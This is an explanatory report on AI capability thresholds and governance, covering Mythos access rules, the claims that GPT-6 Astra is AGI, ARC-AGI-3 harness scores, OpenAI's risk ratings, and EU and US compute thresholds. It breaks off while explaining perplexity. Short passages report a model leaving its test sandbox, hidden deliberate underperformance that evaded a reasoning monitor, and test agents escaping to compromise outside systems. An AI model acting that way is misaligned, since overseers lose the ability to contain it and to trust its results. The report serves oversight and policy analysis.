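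The conditions on users have also become much easier to meet. In April, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. By November, an independent security researcher with a paid account and a photo ID could apply to use Mythos 5.2, a stronger model, and expect an answer in about two days. Using it to write exploits still requires a higher tier of access. The change may be reasonable now that defenders have had time to prepare, but Anthropic had not announced in advance what would justify relaxing the conditions, or set a score that would justify imposing them.

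### Internal use and copied weights

Conditions on customers apply only once a model is released. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for weeks before the April announcement, and in that time it found serious flaws in every major operating system. A rule that took effect at release would not have covered those weeks, when few outsiders knew the model existed and a theft or a careless experiment could have done great damage.

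The June export order also applied within the company, where it barred Anthropic's foreign employees. But it restricted people by nationality and did not limit what the model was allowed to do. Anthropic has since voluntarily promised to give government testers access, before broad release, to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security. That testing may still come long after internal use begins.

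Checking users also does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, Mythos 5.1 went outside the test environment in 21 percent of scenarios. An honest security team could give such a model permission to test one system and find that it had entered another, so the team would also need to limit the model's access.

The arrangement would fail more completely if someone stole the model's weights. The classifiers, identity checks and usage records are separate from the weights, so a thief would get the model without them. The thief could probably also remove the model's safety training, as users did with Llama 2. Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, the public version's weights need the same protection as the restricted version's.

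Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the model, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic says this practice, called distillation, happens on an industrial scale, and that its newest protections reduce the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 percent. To collect as much as before, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many requests. That would be expensive and easier to detect, but a well-funded competitor might still try, and could release the resulting model without safeguards.

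While training the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limited improvement in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models. Because the limit was built in during training, it applies to everyone who uses the model, including Anthropic's own staff. It would also remain if the model were stolen, at least until the thief retrained it. This partly confirms Mowshowitz's suspicion that Anthropic had weakened the model, but it does not establish that the aim was to stay below the company's research threshold.

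Limits like this need to be public. If a developer hides one, outside testers may mistake a restricted model for a weak one and underestimate what it could do if someone removed the restriction. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier restricted the use of Fable 5 for AI research without telling users, and withdrew that policy after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage".

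Anthropic's conditions also do not apply to other developers. If a competitor released an equally capable model without safeguards, keeping Mythos restricted would mostly inconvenience defenders. After the June suspension, Anthropic called for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

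## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without calling it AGI. Five months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, and within days senior figures at two companies were talking about the arrival of AGI. Their statements did not affect the conditions of Astra's release, which OpenAI had already based largely on the model's hacking ability.

### What the companies' leaders said

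Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the claim cautiously at a press briefing for the launch on September 3, 2026. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect because the clause with Microsoft had ended, and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

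He was even vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next model would cross "most people's AGI threshold". The closest he came to a definition was a system that behaves as people would expect a real AI to, learning from its users and adapting to their needs. This may be an honest description of a gradual change, but it is too vague to use in a safety rule.

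On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of the chips that companies use to train AI, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI had trained Astra on about 100,000 Nvidia chips, so Huang was also advertising his own product.

Jensen Huang had made a similar claim in March, which, if correct, would mean that AGI arrived before Astra. Field reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’* that he made the claim on Lex Fridman's podcast and then seemed to retreat slightly. He cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026).

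Sam Altman dismissed AGI as an unhelpful term in 2025, but Siegler writes that he has since joined Brockman in suggesting that people may look back on Astra's release as the moment AGI arrived. OpenAI has an interest in keeping the term in use because it raises money on the promise of building AGI.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more guarded. In *An Alien Mind*, published on the same day as Huang's post, Pachocki (2026) does not call Astra AGI, and he lists a "personal AGI" for everyone among the company's goals. He argues that AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, without matching all of them. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped developers would slow down voluntarily until shared safety standards were in place, and later proposed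 limits based on how well a model predicts text.

Critics questioned OpenAI's motives for such warnings too. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* suggests that regulation could slow OpenAI's cheaper competitors before OpenAI goes public. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that the company had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Pachocki's argument is still stronger than Huang's claim because it gives reasons others can examine and does not depend on the definition of AGI.

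Brockman could have used the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it requires a highly autonomous system, and the evidence of autonomy was weak. Fortune (2026) reports that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. This evidence concerns OpenAI's agents in general, so it does not settle whether Astra qualified as AGI, but it makes it hard to argue that the company had already met its own definition.

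### Astra's results and the gaps in them

AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, responded on September 10 by comparing Astra's published results with tests researchers had proposed over several decades. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain from its design. Astra had not been directly tested on some other proposed components of general intelligence.

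The list also includes Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Astra could not attempt this without a robot. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage devised a test of ten very different tasks and decided in advance that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited the test in his reply to Huang.

A missing test result leaves a claim of AGI unsupported and can be a reason to withhold the label, even though the model has not failed the test. If the missing result concerns a dangerous ability, the developer should assume the model may have that ability and keep the safeguards when releasing it, because the developer cannot show that the model is safe.

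The available results were uneven. OpenAI reported large gains in computer use, mathematics and hacking. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, which was the best result in OpenAI's comparison and more than double its predecessor's, but still well short of reliable. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as the model it replaced and five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1. By that measure, any argument that Astra's general ability made it AGI would also apply to Fable 5.1.

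Some of the published numbers also changed after the launch. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five altered metrics, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. That is plausible, but a regulator with a fixed pass mark would need a rule for which run counts.

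The most impressive achievement that week came from an unreleased OpenAI model more capable than Astra. On September 8, OpenAI announced that this model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Astra wrote the proof in a form that a computer could check, and verified it. Astra had also made smaller discoveries of its own. For example, it helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The previous best bound was 240.

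AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the combined achievements of several OpenAI systems. Distinguishing between these systems also matters for safety, because OpenAI was already using a stronger model internally while people argued about whether the released one was AGI.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Much of the excitement about Astra came from its score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must explore to work out the rules and the goal, then plan their moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that created the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the test rewards players for using few actions. To set a baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

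ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses and got very different scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference in scores comes from what the model can carry over from one move to the next. With the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write down. The adapted harness also preserved its private reasoning and condensed long records into summaries. This mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra did much better with no reasoning effort on the adapted harness than with maximum effort on the standard one. The better runs were also cheaper, with the 99.9 percent score costing about $19,000 and the 62.7 percent score about $26,000.

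OpenAI had noticed the effect in July, when it investigated the low scores of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The model also produced about a sixth as much text.

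OpenAI has a fair case for the adapted harness, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago and any developer can use the same settings. ARC Prize has a reasonable case for the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Scores from the two harnesses should not be compared with each other, but many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent on the adapted harness with Sol's 7.8 percent on the standard one. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still eight times Sol's score.

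Other developers can produce the same jump. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16 to 99.95 percent without changing the model. If 99.9 percent made Astra an AGI, Opus 5 would be one too, but only when run with the right harness. A regulator who had set the threshold at 80 percent and tested Opus 5 with the standard harness would have left it out of the category, and an outside developer could then have raised its score well above 80 percent.

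ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation still considered Astra a major advance. With the adapted harness and maximum effort, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

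In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapted harness and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Only the standard version of the test can still show improvement, but it partly measures how well a model copes with losing its train of thought.

### Judging the definition before the system

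A framework for assessing claims like these had appeared in June 2026. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* calls it DAF-AGI, and its purpose is to assess definitions of AGI before anyone applies them to a system. It rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Competent people could agree on whether a system had passed.
- The definition requires breadth, across areas that nobody can change after seeing the results.
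- It is clear whether the system has to act autonomously.
- It specifies the standard of comparison, such as a median adult or an expert.
- The rule keeps a comparable meaning over time, and revisions do not apply to results that people already know.

There is no total score, because a total could hide a serious weakness. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who can revise it. A financial interest is a reason to have someone else certify the result, but it does not make a definition wrong.

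The paper then applies different families of definitions to a typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Family of definitions | What counts as success | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Doing tasks as well as people or better | Passes |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence of replacement |
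| Capability levels | Reaching a level on a scale such as Google DeepMind's | Does not pass |
| Psychometric | Matching a human profile on tests of cognition | Does not pass |
| Skill acquisition | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | Does not pass |

A sixth position rejects the idea that AGI has a yes-or-no answer.

The claim passes only under the performance family of definitions, which rates low on the criteria of breadth, autonomy and standard of comparison, mainly because the person making the claim can choose the tasks and the people to compare the system with. Brockman and Huang specified neither. Their claims look weaker still on the audit's questions, because each man worked for a company that benefited from the claim and judged it himself. The outside body that had tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 declined to call it AGI.

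The verdicts are not a finding about Astra. J. E. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, rated them and ran the demonstration, and acknowledges that other people still need to test whether they would reach the same ratings. The paper also relies on evidence from 2024 and 2025. For example, its case against the claim under the skill-acquisition definition cites a best competition score of 24 percent on an earlier ARC test, while OpenAI reports 95 percent for Astra on ARC-AGI-2. The two scores are not directly comparable, because competition entries run under strict limits on computing power, but someone would need to repeat this part of the assessment for Astra.

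The framework's purpose also limits its use for safety. It is meant to settle whether AGI has arrived, so it favours definitions that resist false claims. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition meant to trigger protective action early should tolerate more false positives, and that the criteria would need to be weighted differently. A definition that identified AGI beyond dispute, but only after people had used the system for a year, could do well under DAF-AGI and still be a poor safety trigger.

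### The risk levels that governed the release

OpenAI had to decide how to release Astra without waiting for anyone to settle the definition. It used the risk levels in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results:

| Danger | Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Critical, the first OpenAI model to reach it | Found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system |
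| Biological and chemical weapons | High | Passed the warning level on three of four tests for help to novices, and on none of the four harder tests |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Solved 78 percent of a set of real research bugs, below the warning level |

In the browser test, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, was less sure of Astra's abilities. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 hardest-style challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target. The targets and methods differed, so both results may be right, and OpenAI was sensible to act on the more worrying one.

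OpenAI was also deliberately cautious in its biological rating. Astra refused many of the questions, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to avoid underestimating the model's capabilities. One of the three passes depended on this adjustment, which raised the score on a test of practical laboratory knowledge from 63 to 90 percent.

There is more reason to doubt the self-improvement rating. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes on one set of questions, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect Astra underperforming in secret. This weakens any rating based on a low score, although it does not show that Astra did so, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol overall.

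Well before the launch, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, then strengthened its precautions while it gathered evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. Some of this delay followed an incident, not involving Astra, in which agents running a hacking test escaped and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

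The rules covered internal deployment too. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated risky work and monitored all tool use, with staff on call to stop anything dangerous. A model based on Astra had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before it became available to most employees as a coding agent.

OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access to Astra on September 3, and paying ChatGPT users and developers over the next few days. The public version refused advanced hacking work. OpenAI at first reserved that capability for a small group of testers and planned to extend it to approved defenders through a scheme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to write a demonstration exploit under the standard safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue access.

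OpenAI also added a system that watches for signs that an agent is exceeding its instructions and can pause it. The system runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the system responds. For some requests from outside software, it cannot connect one step with the next or stop the work automatically. These gaps are significant because the model can break into other systems, whether or not it is called AGI.

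The AGI label had little effect on how OpenAI classified Astra's risks. OpenAI announced the Critical rating and its main safeguards on September 1, two days before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era and five days before Huang's post. OpenAI's updates to the system card during the rest of September clarified the alignment tests, corrected some health scores and added new products. OpenAI recorded no change to Astra's risk levels because of claims about AGI.

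### Is AGI a milestone?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of predictions of sudden change from AI, had argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that such announcements should make little difference. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which obviously worked and had immediate effects. A company that declares AGI gives businesses and governments nothing definite to act on. The effects of AI depend on how people adopt it and how much power they give it, which nobody can predict from a system's abilities at release. They conclude that people could meaningfully identify a system as AGI only in retrospect.

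Astra fits this argument well. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that even investors were unmoved. But the same release counts against the broader claim that capability thresholds have no immediate consequences. OpenAI delayed training and restricted access because it thought Astra might have crossed a threshold for hacking. That threshold was useful because, unlike AGI, it described a particular danger and OpenAI had already attached safeguards to it.

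In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving rapidly. They take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects, and they want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. This work, such as repairing vulnerable software before attackers have models like Astra, can start without settling whether AGI has arrived.

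One reply is that a label can matter because people react to it, even if the technology has not changed sharply. Huang's post prompted AGI Society to list which tests Astra had and had not taken, and reporters looked closely at how Astra had scored 99.9 percent. A legislator might find it easier to get a hearing on safety when companies say AGI is here. Such a capable model would have drawn some of this scrutiny anyway, so it is hard to know how much the label added.

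The label could also make people complacent. Siegler objected that declaring AGI wrongly suggests the world will change overnight. Someone who hears twice in one year that AGI has arrived, and sees ordinary life continue both times, may conclude that the warnings about advanced AI were exaggerated. That would be a poor inference from Astra, because OpenAI had kept the model's most dangerous abilities from most of its users.

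## Training compute and the term "Super Intelligence" in law

Legislators have also set rules for advanced AI without defining AGI. They usually rely on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). European law sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and American rules have used 10^26. The US government has adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, although researchers use the term for systems well beyond AGI.

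### The European line at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*. This is a much lower bar than AGI because it involves no comparison with people. Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are capable or widespread enough to do serious harm across the EU.

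*Article 51*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, puts a model in this stricter class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve, as it would under Hassabis's plan. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has such capabilities.

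The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Under *Article 52*, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as a systemic risk. Safeguards therefore apply when there is doubt, as they did under Anthropic's 2025 policy.

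The Commission can also designate a model below the compute line, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, the compute and the kinds of input and output. The Act's full list adds autonomy, access to tools and the number of users, so it is closer to Aguirre's tests than the compute line is. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. But someone has to examine a model before the Commission can designate it this way, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described the Commission as under-resourced.

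According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, providers of models in this class must test them with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) adds that providers must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and misuse. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and companies had a year to comply. None of these duties requires the Commission to approve a model before release.

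The Act covers some internal deployment. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes models used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights. A developer that used a model only to speed up its own research might be able to argue that neither condition applied. That would be a serious gap, because automated research is one of the main dangers identified in the companies' own frameworks.

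### The American lines at 10^26 FLOP

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The lower threshold was sensible because a narrow biological model can be dangerous with far less compute than a chatbot.

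President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so its 10^26 threshold has no legal force as of December 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) called the order's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome".

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same number. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The developer must publish a report on each new frontier model before or when releasing it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

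Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but a small company with a large investor could train an equally dangerous model.

### A worked estimate

Developers can estimate training compute in two ways, and European Commission (2025) guidelines cover both. One uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their effective speed and the training time. The other uses the model's design. For a standard language model,

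training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

A model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 3.6 times the European threshold but 36 percent of the American one. The table compares this medium model with three other hypothetical models.

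| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | EU line (10^25) | California line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Sparse | 50 billion of 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Medium | 300 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Large | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

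The 2023 order would have treated the four models the same way as California's law. The sparse model has as many parameters as the large one but uses only a twentieth of them for each token, so it needs a twentieth of the compute. It would probably be less capable than the large model, but not twenty times less.

### Ability that the count misses

Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses to answer questions, but a model can do better if it spends longer on each answer. The medium model needs about 6 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 3 × 10^14 FLOP, and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as much. The model's training compute is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in both cases. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, more reasoning effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score considerably without additional training.

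Training a model to reason adds to its total training compute, but perhaps not by much. If the developer used another 10 percent for reinforcement learning, the medium model's total would rise to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That would still be well below California's threshold, even if the model had become far better at mathematics and programming.

Fine-tuning by customers can take even less compute. Training the medium model on another billion tokens of specialist biology, for example, would take a customer 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.005 percent of the original compute. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties under the EU guidelines only after using more than a third of the original compute. For this model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, over 6,000 times what the customer used.

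This rule is reasonable for a company that teaches a chatbot about its products, but a small change can also remove a model's safeguards, as it did with Llama 2. Toh and Jain argue that testing the original model is therefore a poor way to assess the modified versions, which nobody has to test before people use them.

A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's answers. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them generated by the medium model. Training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the text takes another 6 × 10^23, for a total of 2.4 × 10^24, about a quarter of the European threshold. The AI Act counts computation for generating training data, but the total would normally leave out the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the medium model, which Aguirre's proposed cap would include.

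A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate with time. As with Aguirre's caps, better algorithms let developers train stronger models below it, while cheaper computing pushes more ordinary models above it. The Commission can amend the threshold, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* provides for this as algorithms and hardware improve. But the Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep catching models of a given ability, and would probably have to raise it to keep the class limited to the most advanced models. The July 2026 text still has the original 10^25.

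### The case for compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before the model exists, which is an advantage over any test of ability. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance. If a developer trained the medium model on 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, training would take about 52 days. The model would cross the European threshold on day 15, but the developer could have notified the Commission before training began.

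Early notice is especially valuable for internal deployment because it leaves time to check the company's security and arrange tests before the company starts using the model.

A model also cannot change its training compute by deliberately doing badly on a test. A developer could still falsify its chip records or divide the work between several data centres, but either would be harder to hide than choosing favourable test questions.

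Toh and Jain recommend using compute to set a minimum level of scrutiny for models above a threshold. Any model could face more scrutiny if tests found dangerous abilities. The European system partly works this way, since the Commission can designate models below the threshold. A regulator could use compute to decide when to test a model, as Anthropic did in 2024, but not to choose the safeguards, because training on virology can take the same compute as training on poetry.

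### AGI and superintelligence in American bills

The federal defence authorisation act of December 2025 mentions AGI, and required the Pentagon to set up a committee to study technologies that could lead to it. This is a planning duty for the government, and a company's release of a model doesn't trigger it.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a September 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that meets three conditions or could easily be modified to meet them. It operates autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and may be able to improve itself in ways that could escape human control. The second condition is close to the usual definition of AGI, so the bill's definition could cover an early AGI that was autonomous and able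 to improve itself.

The bill's main restrictions, however, depend on training compute rather than on this definition. A developer would have to put a system through a federal testing programme before release if training had used more than 10^26 operations. Officials running the programme would use the definition mainly to study how likely AI systems are to become superintelligent and to advise Congress on what to do.

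In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the penalty for breaking the ban would be comparable to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

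With penalties that severe, a developer needs to know before training whether the finished system would be illegal. The developer cannot be certain of this under a definition based on human performance, which is also a problem for Aguirre's rules on approval before training. A ban would therefore need either an earlier indicator, such as compute, or a duty to stop training when tests showed that the system was approaching the prohibited level.

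### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their official communications. According to the text published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order's stated reason is that today's frontier systems far exceed what people imagined when the field was named.

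But the order applies the new name to much more than frontier systems. It uses the existing legal definition of AI, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* gives as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people. Spam filters, film recommendation software and BabyAGI all meet this definition, so all three are now "Super Intelligence" in federal documents.

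The order has little immediate legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that it changes no statute, imposes no obligations on private parties and has no penalties. Trump later called people who still say "Artificial Intelligence" "THE ENEMY", and said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably require a formal process and could face a free speech challenge.

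The order could matter more if Congress changes the definition. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities of frontier systems. A narrower definition could bring the term closer to its original meaning. But if Congress also replaced the definition of AI in existing statutes with the narrower one, those laws could stop covering ordinary systems. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the broad definition on December 6.

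For now, the order and researchers define "Super Intelligence" in incompatible ways. If Congress required safety tests for every "Super Intelligence" system before release, the requirement would cover spam filters under the order's definition but might cover nothing on the market under the one researchers use. Legislators can avoid this by defining the term in each law, but then the term alone would not identify advanced systems.

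Official documents are harder to interpret because readers often have no definition to consult. The National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* warns companies that a federal document that never mentions AI may be using the new term instead. Giella found both terms on the same government web pages. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", so a company may need different words for the same product in federal and state filings.

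Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for a frontier language model that is "close to, or has reached," superintelligence. This would restore the distinction between ordinary and very advanced AI. It would also create a category much like early AGI, but for more capable systems, and somebody would have to decide how close to superintelligence a model must be to qualify.

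### The White House Accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Despite its title, the Accord is aimed at companies that train and deploy "frontier models", so its authors needed a different term for the most advanced systems. It asks for four layers of oversight:

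- Controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and prevent unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and ensures that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the others.

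Because the monitoring starts during training, the Accord covers internal deployment more directly than the EU's Act does. None of the four layers depends on a compute figure or a test score, which avoids the problems of a fixed threshold but leaves the companies much freedom to decide how much monitoring each model needs.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the White House announced dates for the six signatories (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

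The deadline for the auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so some auditors may begin without knowing what to check the controls against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies have instead promised to meet regularly and develop shared standards. Until those standards exist, one company could pass its audit and another fail, even if their safeguards were equally good.

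The Accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", and an unfavourable audit would not automatically delay a release. Arnold & Porter still warn that regulators or private parties could accuse a company of deceptive practices if it broke its public promises, and that the SEC could act if a listed company had misled investors. Courts might also treat the four layers as ordinary care, even for companies that never signed. The Accord suggests that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

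Trump's earlier order on AI security, from June 2026, also relies on cooperation. It encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to models 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A month is enough time to run many of the tests for dangerous abilities, but developers can decline to give early access.

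## OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

A fixed limit on training compute allows stronger and stronger models as training methods improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit based on how well a model predicts text instead. OpenAI published his proposal on November 22, 2026, with scores for its own models going back to GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT. Companies rarely release such scores, which reveal their progress to competitors.

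### How the measure works

A language model processes text as tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To score a model, testers give it held-out text, which it did not see in training, and record the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually followed. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

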